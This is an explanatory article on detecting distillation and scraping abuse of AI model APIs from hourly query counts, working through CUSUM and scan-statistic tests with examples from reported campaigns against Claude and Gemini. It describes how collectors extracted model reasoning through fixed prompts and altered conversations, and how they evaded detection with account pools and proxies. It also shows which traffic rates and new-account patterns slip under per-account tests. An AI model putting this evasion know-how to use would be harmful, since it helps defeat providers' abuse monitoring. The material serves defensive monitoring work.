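# Detecting abuse of AI model APIs from query counts: sequential change detection on Poisson data

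## Query counts, the Poisson model and how an alarm is judged

An AI model API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers and receive the model's answers. The provider needs to record those requests, if only for billing, so it can count how many each account sends in an hour. A rise in that count may mean that the customer's business has grown, or that somebody is collecting the model's answers in bulk, against the provider's terms. Detecting such a rise quickly, without too many false alarms, is a problem that first came up in factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s. Statisticians now call it sequential, or quickest, change detection.

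### Distillation, scraping and what a provider can count

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, calls this authorised distillation. The brief contrasts it with adversarial distillation, in which a collector often has covert or indirect access, obtains only the teacher's outputs and breaks the developer's terms by training on them. A distillation campaign is the unauthorised mass collection of a model's answers for adversarial distillation. Scraping is a wider term for the automated bulk collection of a service's output for any purpose, such as building a dataset to sell.

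Distillation, which trains a student model on another model's answers, takes many queries because each request yields one answer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the student's capabilities depend in part on how many outputs the collector can obtain. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that some collectors want answers to train on directly, while others want tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. The three campaigns it describes came to over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. A provider that examines accounts one at a time therefore has far less data to judge each one than the total suggests.

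Volume also matters to the defender because a single request reveals little. One prompt that Anthropic reproduces asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and ground its conclusions in real data, which any honest customer might ask. It became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The query count is the number of requests that an account or group of accounts sends in a fixed period, here usually an hour. A provider can count requests by account, region, model or a combination of these, such as one region's requests to the newest model between 2 and 3 p.m., without access to the text of the prompts. This breakdown depends on correct labels, which a provider may not have. In a September 2026 advisory, summarised by AFCEA, a US association for defence communications, American security agencies said that Chinese AI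 companies avoid detection by going through several cloud providers and through aggregators that jumble user metadata. This may make the counts by account or region wrong, though the total remains correct.

### The Poisson model

Take an account with a baseline rate of 20 queries an hour, the average when nothing is wrong. (The figure is an assumption, as is every per-account baseline in the worked examples.) Cut the hour into a great many short slots and suppose that each slot has the same small chance of containing a request, whatever happened in the other slots. The hourly count then follows the Poisson distribution. With λ for the baseline rate, the probability of exactly k queries is

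P(k) = e^(−λ) · λ^k / k!

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. At a mean of 20 queries an hour, the standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5.

An hour with 30 queries lies 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of 30 or more is about 2.2%, or roughly one hour in 46. For someone watching only this account, such an hour is unusual and worth a glance. Among 100,000 accounts with the same baseline, about 2,200 reach 30 in any given hour even when no customer has changed their behavior.

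The sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so the total over 24 hours is Poisson with mean 480 and standard deviation 21.9. The model assumes that requests arrive independently, but people work in sessions and software sends requests in batches. Real counts therefore often vary more than the model allows (overdispersion), and false-alarm figures computed from the model are then too optimistic.

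### Why a fixed hourly limit is slow

The simplest alarm flags an account whenever its hourly query count reaches a fixed limit. Factories have used this rule, called the Shewhart chart after the engineer Walter Shewhart, for about a century.

- The **change point** is the unknown moment at which the rate shifts from the baseline to a higher value. If an account averages 20 queries an hour until 14:00 on Tuesday and 25 an hour from then on, its change point is 14:00 on Tuesday.
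- The **average run length** is the mean time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. With a limit of 39, the account above has a 0.011% chance of setting off the alarm in any hour, so its average run length is about 9,200 hours, a little over a year.
- The **detection delay** is the time from the change point to the alarm. An alarm at 20:00 on that Tuesday has a delay of six hours.

A higher alarm threshold gives a longer average run length between false alarms but also a longer detection delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), illustrates this with a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the running statistic raised an alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it had already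 caused a false alarm at observation 112.

If the account's rate doubles to 40 queries an hour, more than half of all hours reach the limit of 39, and the alarm comes within two hours on average. If the rate rises only to 25, each hour has a 0.57% chance of reaching 39. The average delay is then about 176 hours, during which the account sends about 880 queries above its baseline. Lowering the limit to 30 cuts this delay to between five and six hours but causes a false alarm every 46 hours on average.

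The smaller rise is clear in the daily total. Over one day the account sends about 600 queries against an expected 480, and this excess of 120 is 5.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for the excess in a single hour. An excess of δ queries an hour grows to δ·w over w hours, while the standard deviation grows only to √(λ·w), so the excess measured in standard deviations grows with the square root of w. A rule that considers each hour separately ignores this accumulated evidence, a defect that Xie and colleagues call "information loss". They also report that, for a given false-alarm rate, the fixed limit has the highest probability of catching a change at the moment it occurs, which makes it hard to beat for a sudden large jump.

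Replacing the hourly limit with a daily one would expose the rise to 25, but the provider could then react up to a day late to a jump to 400. Nobody knows beforehand which window will fit. A better test adds up evidence hour by hour and stops as soon as there is enough, which requires a unit for measuring evidence.

### Log-likelihood ratio and relative entropy

The **log-likelihood ratio** measures how much better a raised rate explains a count than the baseline rate does. Write λ₀ for the baseline and λ₁ for the raised rate. Divide the Poisson probability of the count x under λ₁ by its probability under λ₀, and take the natural logarithm. The factorials cancel, which leaves

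ℓ(x) = x · ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. For a baseline of 20 and a raised rate of 30, an hour with 30 queries scores +2.16 nats because that count is e^2.16, or 8.7, times as probable at the raised rate as at the baseline. An hour with 20 queries scores −1.89, and the score turns positive between 24 and 25 queries. Scores from independent hours can be added together.

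**Relative entropy** is the average log-likelihood ratio gained per period once the rate has changed. For Poisson counts it is

I = λ₁ · ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

After a rise from 20 to 30 queries an hour, the average score is 2.16 nats an hour. After a rise from 20 to 25, it is 0.58. Before the change, the average score is negative (−1.89 and −0.54 nats an hour, respectively), so a running sum drifts downwards while the account behaves normally and upwards after the change point. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test uses this change in direction to detect the rise.

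Relative entropy, I, also gives an estimate of how long detection must take. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), an overview of tests that watch many data streams, cites a lower bound on the average delay. When the required average run length γ is large, no procedure can have an average delay much shorter than ln(γ)/I. The average depends on when the change occurs, so the bound applies to the least favourable change point. In the paper's simulation, which used normally distributed data, CUSUM's worst-case delay grew linearly with the logarithm of the average run length, at the rate the formula predicts.

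For γ = 10,000 hours, the numerator is 9.2 nats. The table compares the resulting delays with those of the fixed limit of 39, which has nearly the same average run length.

| Rate after the change (baseline 20, assumed) | Relative entropy, nats per hour | Average delay, fixed limit of 39 | Delay by ln(γ)/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.58 | 176 hours | 16 hours |
| 30 | 2.16 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
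| 40 | 7.73 | 1.7 hours | 1.2 hours |

Accumulation cuts the detection delay by a factor of eleven for the smallest rise and by almost nothing for the largest. The delays in the last column are approximate. At a run length of 10,000 hours, a real test's delay can be a few hours shorter or longer. The formula also assumes that the test is set to the correct raised rate, and a test tuned to a doubling is slow to detect a 25% rise.

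### Many accounts at once

An average run length of 10,000 hours, about fourteen months, sounds comfortable. Xie and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as its reciprocal, which here is one ten-thousandth of a false alarm per account per hour. A provider that runs the same test on each of 100,000 accounts therefore gets

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 false alarms an hour,

or 240 a day. The sum does not depend on the accounts being independent of one another. If they tend to rise together, the long-run average stays at ten an hour and the alarms arrive in clumps.

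If the provider wants one false alarm a day across all its accounts, each test needs an average run length of 2.4 million hours, or 274 years. The detection delay grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the run length. For the rise from 20 to 25 queries an hour, the estimated delay goes from 16 hours to about 25. Smaller rises add more hours. For an account that goes from 20 queries an hour to 21, the estimate increases from about 374 hours to 597, an extra nine days.

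Ten false alarms an hour do little harm if each one only adds an item to a queue for automatic checking, but a great deal if each one suspends a customer. Halme and Koivunen list adjusting for many simultaneous tests among the main difficulties of the multi-stream problem, because error measures designed for one stream don't describe errors across all of them.

A false positive rate is also ambiguous without its denominator. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report published by The Straits Times in October 2026, quotes Anthropic as giving its safety system "a false positive rate of less than 0.1%" but does not give the denominator. With 100,000 legitimate accounts, a rate of 0.1% would produce 100 false alarms in all if each account were tested once, or 100 an hour if each were tested every hour.

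### What providers have published about their own detection

No provider appears to have published an account of running CUSUM or a scan statistic on Poisson counts of its API traffic. In February 2026 Anthropic listed classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools for finding coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. Its October post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), reports early evidence of a reduction of around 90 to 99% in harvested data. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the measures behind that figure include a two-stage classifier, limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, account bans and usage caps. Usage caps, which are fixed limits on volume, are the closest of these to a count test. Companies have good reason to keep their thresholds secret, so the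 lack of published accounts is weak evidence about which tests they run.

Related methods exist for other monitoring problems. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) adapts CUSUM to counts of calls at a call centre, where the baseline varies with the season. The security company Splunk published a rule, *Abnormally High Number Of Cloud Infrastructure API Calls*, that compares a user's volume of cloud calls with a baseline distribution. Splunk has since withdrawn it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies change detection to AI model APIs from the customer's side. It describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints, over more than four months, for signs that a provider had altered its model.

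The closest academic work on detecting abuse tests the content of queries. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert queries into numerical representations of their meaning and compare batches of 1,500 with past legitimate traffic. They set the threshold from legitimate traffic alone. Their detector flagged 59% of batches in which one query in twenty came from an attacker, and 93.7% of batches in which one in ten did. Because every batch has the same number of queries, the comparison leaves out how fast they arrived, which a count test uses.

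Applying count tests to the 2026 campaigns therefore means taking the volumes that the providers published, assuming a baseline rate for the accounts involved, and calculating when, if ever, the tests would have raised an alarm.

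## A steep rise in single accounts: the Alibaba campaign and the CUSUM test

Of the distillation campaigns Anthropic has described, the largest is also the one that counting each account's queries is most likely to detect. According to Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba made over 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of at most about 857 a day for each account, or 36 an hour if the accounts ran around the clock.

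The operators wanted Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before its answer. Anthropic says they added a fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude write this reasoning between text tags, and that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train its Qwen models. After Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one account's query count may include requests from several senders.

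All of these figures are Anthropic's own. Alibaba does not appear to have answered the September report in public. It had not responded to an earlier version of the accusation either, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and put the accusation down to anxiety about losing technological dominance. (Anthropic's September report accuses SenseTime, too, of training on Claude transcripts, which it allegedly bought from data vendors.)

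The earlier version came in a letter to two US senators, dated 10 June. It counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The average account sent about 26 queries a day over those 45 days, or about one an hour. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after 5 June, and the daily volume more than tripled. But Anthropic may have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba as it investigated, in which case the rise was smaller.

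The difference between one query an hour and 36 greatly affects a test that monitors each account separately. The worked example below uses the peak rate and assumes that each account had a baseline of 20 queries an hour, though nobody has published the actual baseline.

### From Wald's test to a running sum

The CUSUM test developed from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War for inspecting goods. Applied to an account's query counts, Wald's test compares two hypotheses, that the account's rate is the baseline λ₀ or that it is the raised rate λ₁, and adds up the log-likelihood ratio as the counts come in. It continues until the sum reaches an upper boundary, where it accepts the raised rate, or a lower boundary, where it accepts the baseline.

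An API provider can't accept the baseline once and for all, because an account that is normal today may change next Thursday. The British statistician E. S. Page dealt with this in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). He put the lower boundary at zero and started a new test every time the sum reached it. For Poisson counts, with x_t for the queries in hour t, this gives

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t · ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀))

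The alarm goes off when S_t reaches the threshold h. Because of the reset, S_t is always the largest total log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting hours so far, so the provider doesn't have to guess when the rise began. The hour after the last reset is an estimate of the change point.

For a baseline of 20 and a design rate of 30, each hour scores 0.405 nats per query, less 10. The score is zero at

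k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀) = 10 / 0.405 = 24.7 queries,

which statisticians call the reference value. Hours above it push the sum up and hours below it pull the sum down. Dividing everything by 0.405 turns the test into arithmetic that a clerk could do: add the hour's queries, subtract 24.7, and never go below zero. James Lucas set out designs in this form in *Counted Data CUSUM's* (1985), which brought Page's scheme to counts of defects and accidents.

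In the following table, the rate rises from 20 to 30 after the fourth hour. The counts are invented for illustration. The threshold is 14.7 nats, for reasons explained below.

| Hour | Queries | Score, nats | Running sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −1.08 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | −3.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | +0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 18 | −2.70 | 0 |
| 5 | 31 | +2.57 | 2.57 |
| 6 | 26 | +0.54 | 3.11 |
| 7 | 35 | +4.19 | 7.30 |
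| 8 | 23 | −0.67 | 6.63 |
| 9 | 33 | +3.38 | 10.01 |
| 10 | 29 | +1.76 | 11.77 |
| 11 | 34 | +3.79 | 15.55 (alarm) |

The busy third hour raises the CUSUM slightly, and the quiet fourth hour returns it to zero. After the change, one below-average hour lowers the sum by only 0.67 nats, so most of its earlier gain remains. The alarm comes seven hours after the change, when the account has sent 71 queries above its baseline. No single hour reached 39 queries, the fixed limit used earlier.

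### Choosing the threshold

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that the average run length of a CUSUM test is at least e^h, which lets us choose h without simulation. While the account behaves normally, the likelihood ratio (the exponential of the summed scores) has an average of exactly 1, so the probability that it ever reaches e^h is at most 1/e^h. Each stretch of the CUSUM between resets is one attempt to reach e^h, so on average at most one attempt in e^h ends in a false alarm. Each attempt takes at least an hour, so the mean time to a false alarm is at least e^h hours.

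One false alarm a day across 100,000 accounts is an average of one per account every 2.4 million hours. For that goal, the bound gives a threshold of ln(2,400,000) = 14.7 nats, the value in the table. The provider can calculate it with a single logarithm, but the bound assumes that the Poisson model and the baseline are right.

Lorden also defined the usual standard for judging delay, which is the average time from the change to the alarm under the worst possible change point and the worst possible history before it. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero. Lorden showed that CUSUM becomes the best possible test by this standard as the required run length grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the result is exact even without this growth. Among all procedures with at least a given average run length, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay. The theorem assumes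 independent counts, a known baseline and a known raised rate. An API provider can't be certain of any of these, so the theorem rules out a better formula only under ideal conditions.

The bound e^h is cautious. In 1972, D. Brook and D. A. Evans published a method for calculating the exact average run length by treating the running sum as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), which applies CUSUM to sensor tampering in industrial equipment, uses the same method, dividing the range from zero to the threshold into N slices and adding a final state for the alarm, which the chain never leaves. According to the paper, solving integral equations is about as accurate, but the Markov chain is easier to implement.

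A case small enough to do by hand shows how it works. Take an account with a baseline of one query an hour (assumed), a reference value of 2 and an alarm when the sum reaches 3 queries. The sum can then only be 0, 1 or 2, or trigger the alarm. From 0, the alarm needs five or more queries in one hour, which has a probability of 0.4%. From 1 it needs four or more (1.9%) and from 2 it needs three or more (8.0%). Write L₀, L₁ and L₂ for the average number of hours to the alarm from each starting point. Each hour costs one hour and then moves the sum somewhere else, with probabilities taken from the Poisson formula:

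L₀ = 1 + 0.9197·L₀ + 0.0613·L₁ + 0.0153·L₂

L₁ = 1 + 0.7358·L₀ + 0.1839·L₁ + 0.0613·L₂

L₂ = 1 + 0.3679·L₀ + 0.3679·L₁ + 0.1839·L₂

Solving for L₀ gives about 152 hours. A reference value of 2 corresponds to a design rate of 3.5 queries an hour, and the alarm level corresponds to 3.77 nats, so Lorden's lower bound on L₀ is only 43 hours. If the rate jumps to three queries an hour, the same equations with new probabilities give an average delay of 3.4 hours.

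The exact average run length exceeds the bound because the sum usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it, and because a minority of attempts last several hours, which raises the average length of an attempt above the one hour assumed in the bound. With h = 14.7, an approximation that accounts for the jump gives an average run length of about 10 million hours, roughly four times the bound. The 100,000 accounts would then produce a false alarm about every four days. A provider willing to accept one a day could lower the threshold to about 13.2, which would shorten the detection delay by roughly 40 minutes at 30 queries an hour.

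### How long the alarm takes

After the rate changes, the sum climbs at an average speed set by the new rate, and the first-order estimate of the delay is the threshold divided by that speed. At 30 queries an hour, the speed is the relative entropy, 2.16 nats an hour, so the estimated delay is 14.7/2.16 = 6.8 hours. At 36 an hour, the average at the peak of the Alibaba campaign, the sum climbs by an average of 4.60 nats an hour and the estimated delay is 3.2 hours.

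The table compares these with a fixed hourly limit of 46, which has an average run length of about 2.2 million hours. The third column gives the simple estimate corrected for random movement and for the jump past the threshold.

| Rate after the change (baseline 20, assumed) | CUSUM, first-order delay | CUSUM, corrected | Fixed limit of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 108 hours | about 50 hours | 9,400 hours |
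| 30 | 6.8 hours | about 7.5 hours | 253 hours |
| 36 | 3.2 hours | about 3.7 hours | 16 hours |

At 25 queries an hour, the simple formula greatly overestimates the time to detection. The sum gains only 0.14 nats an hour on average but typically moves up or down by about two nats in a single hour, so a run of busy hours usually pushes it over the threshold long before the average gain alone would.

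The provider must choose the design rate in advance, but choosing a rate below the real one adds little delay. A test designed for exactly 36 would have a first-order delay of 2.8 hours, compared with 3.2 hours for the test designed for 30.

The detection delay also depends little on whether the raised traffic still follows the Poisson model. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) notes that most designs assume it does, and that their performance is unclear when the change is more complicated. A script that sends a request every 100 seconds, or 36 an hour, produces counts with almost no variation. But the CUSUM score is a linear function of the count, so its average speed of climb depends only on the average request rate, and the simple delay estimate is still 3.2 hours. The Poisson assumption matters more before the change, because the tails of the distribution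 determine how often the test gives a false alarm.

An account sending 36 queries an hour gets through about 130 before the alarm, given a corrected delay of 3.7 hours. Across 3,500 accounts, that is roughly 470,000 exchanges, or 0.3% of the 151 million. If Anthropic had banned every account at its alarm, the operators would have needed over 22,000 new accounts a day to maintain 3 million exchanges a day. These figures are the best case for the test because they assume a known baseline and a sharp change in every account.

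### Rates that barely move the sum

With this design, the CUSUM test cannot reliably detect a lasting rise from the baseline of 20 queries an hour to a rate below the reference value of 24.7. The average score stays negative at these rates, so the sum keeps falling back to zero however long the rise lasts. At 23 queries an hour, for example, the account sends 15% more than its baseline, but the average score is −0.67 nats an hour.

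The edges of the band are not sharp, because a chance run of busy hours can still set off the alarm. The corrected approximation gives an average wait of about a week at 24 queries an hour, about two months at 23, and a little over two years at 22. These alarms are hardly distinguishable from false ones. In the middle of the band, running the test longer does not give the provider a clearer answer, but checking the total count does. An account at 22 queries an hour exceeds its expected monthly total of 14,400 by 1,440 queries, which is twelve standard deviations.

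A provider can narrow the band by designing for a smaller rise. A CUSUM designed for 25 queries an hour has a reference value of 22.4, but its first-order delay at 30 an hour is 8.7 hours instead of 6.8. Running both tests side by side covers both cases and at worst doubles the false alarms. The provider can offset this by adding 0.7 (the logarithm of 2) to each threshold. Three or four such tests cover most lasting rises. For a burst that ends after an unknown time, the usual tool is the scan statistic.

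The reference value also limits what the test could have detected before June. The average Alibaba account in Anthropic's letter made one query an hour, far below the reference value of any of these designs and even below the assumed baseline. Accounts in the Xiaomi campaign in the September report were also below both, with over 400,000 requests across more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days, or about 13 a day each. Only tests that pool accounts have a chance of detecting activity at these rates.

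### What the fast bans relied on

Anthropic has reportedly banned some accounts much sooner than a CUSUM alarm would have flagged them. Its October post on its defences says that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts, and Clubic, a French technology site, reports that some of the bans came less than two hours after a campaign began.

The test on hourly counts could catch some accounts in two hours, but a provider that banned whole networks that quickly was almost certainly using something else. To collect 14.7 nats in two hours, an account with a baseline of 20 queries an hour must send at least 86. At 36 an hour, it sends 72 on average and reaches 86 only about 6% of the time. The typical account would have to average at least 43 queries an hour.

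According to the September report, Anthropic searches metadata, the information that surrounds a request, for irregular activity that links an account to a proxy service. Proxy services are businesses that resell access through accounts they control. Anthropic then tries to attribute the activity to a specific organisation, so that it can act against all the accounts together instead of banning them one by one. Separate classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, check requests for extraction attempts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) lists correlated internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure as the evidence behind the February attributions.

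KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* lists repetition, similar wording, payment methods and the rhythm of sending as signals that tie accounts to one campaign. Rhythm is close to a query count, and Anthropic may well use counts among these signals. No report gives the weight of each signal.

The two delays also measure different things. The CUSUM delay runs from the change in one account to the alarm on that account. A campaign's two hours run from its start, as Anthropic dates it, to a ban that may include accounts that had sent almost nothing, since one recognised payment card can lead to a thousand accounts. In the Alibaba case every request also contained the same prompt, so once an analyst had found it, a plain text search could find further requests without waiting for statistical evidence. The operators can change the prompt, but it is harder for them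 to cut the volume of 3 million a day without giving up the data.

### The October defences and the 0.1%

In its October post, Anthropic claimed a 90 to 99% reduction, measured in reasoning tokens. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying the number extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". On some days the amount was too small to measure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

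This measure can fall by 99% while the query counts stay the same, because blocked requests still count as queries. Several of the defences work this way. For instance, new API accounts can no longer alter the conversation that came before Claude's reasoning, a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning. According to an Anthropic help page, the API returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks and checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If they don't match, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the blocks removed. The protection applies from the first request and needs no baseline or threshold.

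The 90 to 99% drop should be treated with caution because Anthropic measured it on its own platform. As KultureGeek observes, a drop there doesn't prove that the attackers have given up or that they aren't using other providers. CNN Chile reports Anthropic's statement that attackers divide their traffic between its API, other companies' clouds and rival providers. The company also said that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences, and that it expects the contest with attackers to be permanent. The early figure doesn't reflect such an attempt, so it probably overstates how well the defences work.

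The false-positive rate of "less than 0.1%" still lacks a denominator, but the evidence suggests, without proving, that it is a rate per request. In its report of the post, the Tribune applies the rate to the two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, so the rate concerns the content of requests. CNN Chile, also reporting on the post, writes that the filters may block legitimate requests in under 0.1% of cases. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests in areas where its filters have an error rate below 0.1%, and these charges apply to individual requests.

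Even then, the denominator could be all legitimate requests or all blocked requests. Suppose a provider receives 10 million legitimate requests a day and blocks 1 million requests as extraction. If the rate is 0.1% of legitimate requests, the filters wrongly stop up to 10,000 a day. If it is 0.1% of blocked requests, they wrongly stop about 1,000.

On the first reading, an account that sends 480 legitimate requests a day would have one blocked about every two days at the full 0.1%, assuming that errors fall evenly. They probably don't, because a developer whose product asks the model to explain its reasoning will run into the filter far more often than one whose product translates menus. Clubic notes that legitimate users can also end up paying for blocked requests.

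The CUSUM test's false-alarm rate is one in 2.4 million account-hours. At 20 queries an hour, that is one false alarm for every 48 million requests, of which the classifier, at 0.1%, would wrongly block up to 48,000. But the account test needs a far lower rate before it is allowed to ban accounts automatically, because a wrongful ban cuts off a customer's service, while a classifier error blocks a single answer. The CUSUM figure is also calculated from a model of ideal traffic, whereas Anthropic presumably measured the classifier's rate on real requests.

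### Coding agents and new accounts

The provider cannot tell from a query count why an account became busier. Thirty-six queries an hour is one every 100 seconds. A coding agent, a program in which a model writes and runs software in many small steps, can send requests at that pace because each step is a request. A customer that gives such an agent to its programmers may suddenly go from 20 queries an hour to 36. The CUSUM test will then raise an alarm three or four hours later, correctly detecting the higher rate even though the customer is not abusing the API. A post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, makes a similar point about developers whose products generate heavy, narrowly focused traffic.

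The average run length does not include these alarms, since it describes what happens when nothing has changed. If 1% of 100,000 honest customers raised their usage by half in a given month (an assumption, and probably a low one for a growing service), the test would flag about 1,000 of them, or 33 a day, compared with the planned one false alarm a day. A higher threshold would only delay these alarms, because the evidence of a real, lasting rise eventually passes any threshold. The provider needs a second kind of information, such as the content of the requests or the identity of the customer. Anthropic says it can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse such as resale, which is a milder response to a doubtful alarm than a ban.

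The baseline is the other weak point. This example assumes 20 queries an hour, but a provider has to estimate the figure from an account's past. With one day of data, the standard error of the estimate is √(20/24), or 0.9 queries an hour. If the estimate is one standard error low, at 19.1, and the provider designs for a 50% rise from there, the average run length before a false alarm falls by a factor of about twenty. With a month of data, the standard error is less than 0.2 and the effect is modest.

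A new account has no query history. Anthropic describes the accounts in the Alibaba campaign as fraudulent, and proxy services create such accounts by the thousand. If an account began collecting answers in its first hour, its query counts have no change point. A baseline estimated from its own first day would be 36, and the account would look steady afterwards. The Hacker News quoted Anthropic in February as saying, "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," so bans make detection harder because each replacement also starts with no history.

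The provider can use the typical rate of new accounts instead. If that were two queries an hour (assumed) and the design rate four, a first hour with 36 queries would score 23 nats and set off the alarm at once. An honest customer who connected a coding agent on the first day and sent as many queries would get the same score. New accounts vary widely, so false-alarm figures from a Poisson model with a single rate for all of them are of little use.

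Lucas discussed the fast initial response, a compromise for processes that may already be faulty when monitoring begins. The running sum starts halfway to the threshold instead of at zero. With h = 14.7 the sum starts at 7.35, and an account at 36 queries an hour with a true baseline of 20 reaches the threshold in about 1.6 hours instead of 3.2. An account that really does run at 20 has a probability of at most e^(−7.35), or one in 1,550, of a false alarm before its first reset. A service that gains 10,000 accounts a day would see up to six extra false alarms a day. The provider must still know how many queries the new account would have sent if it were honest.

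## A burst of unknown length: Google's 100,000-prompt campaign and the scan statistic

The CUSUM figures for Alibaba's accounts assumed that each account's rate rose and then stayed high. Many campaigns are instead bursts that end after hours or months, and the provider knows neither their length nor their intensity in advance. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on AI misuse from Google Threat Intelligence Group, includes a case study of one such campaign, which sent more than 100,000 prompts to Google's Gemini models.

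The collectors wanted Gemini's reasoning, which users normally see only as a summary. As part of an attempt to make Gemini write out its reasoning in full, they added an instruction about which language it should think in. The questions covered many kinds of task, and Google inferred that the collectors wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. According to Google, its systems recognised the attack in real time, lowered the risk and protected the internal reasoning. Android Authority's *Can you clone Gemini by asking it enough questions?* (2026) adds that Google blocked the accounts, strengthened its safeguards and declined to name any suspects.

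Google did not publish the campaign's duration, the number of accounts or the signal that revealed the campaign. "Real time" may mean that a filter examined each request as it arrived, or only that Google noticed the campaign while it was still running. The 100,000 prompts are those Google identified, so the true total may be higher.

A later episode looks more like an alarm triggered by query volume. *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, a December 2026 article in The Information citing people with direct knowledge, reports that Chinese developers turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on the same article, adds that Google DeepMind had noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for two Gemini 4 models, with query patterns that resembled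 distillation, and was banning suspicious accounts. Google has not commented publicly.

Whether a provider could have found the 100,000 prompts by counting depends mostly on the duration that Google left out.

### Scoring every window

The scan statistic deals with a burst of unknown length by trying every length. Take a window of time in which the baseline predicts B queries and the provider counts C. If the true rate during the window was μ times the baseline, the log-likelihood ratio is C·ln(μ) − B·(μ − 1). Nobody knows μ, so the test uses the value that makes the ratio largest, which is C/B. The score of the window is then

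C · ln(C/B) − (C − B)

if C is greater than B, and zero otherwise. The scan statistic is the highest score over all the windows. If a window has 60 queries where the baseline predicts 30, the score is 60 × 0.693 − 30, or 11.6 nats.

Suppose an account with a baseline of 10 queries an hour sends 9, 12, 18, 23, 19, 8 and 11 queries in seven successive hours. The table gives the scores of some of the 28 possible windows.

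| Window | Queries C | Expected B | Score, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 4 | 23 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Hours 4–5 | 42 | 20 | 9.2 |
| Hours 3–5 | 60 | 30 | 11.6 |
| Hours 2–5 | 72 | 40 | 10.3 |
| Hours 3–6 | 68 | 40 | 8.1 |
| Hours 1–7 | 100 | 70 | 5.7 |

The window from hour 3 to hour 5 scores highest, so it is also the best estimate of when the burst began and ended. An hourly test would have reached only 6.2 nats, in the busiest hour, and a test on the seven-hour total would have diluted the burst with four ordinary hours.

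### Why many windows need a higher threshold

If the provider had chosen those three hours in advance, the chance of 60 or more queries at the baseline rate would be about one in 1.1 million. A probability like this is at most e^(−score), which is one in 108,000 for a score of 11.6 nats.

But the provider picked the window because it looked busy. The statistician Joseph Naus worked out how much this matters for a window of fixed length w that slides along a period T. In 1982 he published the approximation

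P(no alarm during T) ≈ Q₂ · (Q₃/Q₂)^(T/w − 2)

Q₂ and Q₃ are the probabilities that the count in the sliding window never reaches the limit during a stretch two or three windows long, respectively. Naus gave formulas for both. For a three-hour window, a limit of 60 and a month of 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 0.35%. That is about 3,800 times the chance for a single window, although the month contains only 240 non-overlapping three-hour windows. Among 100,000 such accounts, about 350 would set off at least one false alarm in a month.

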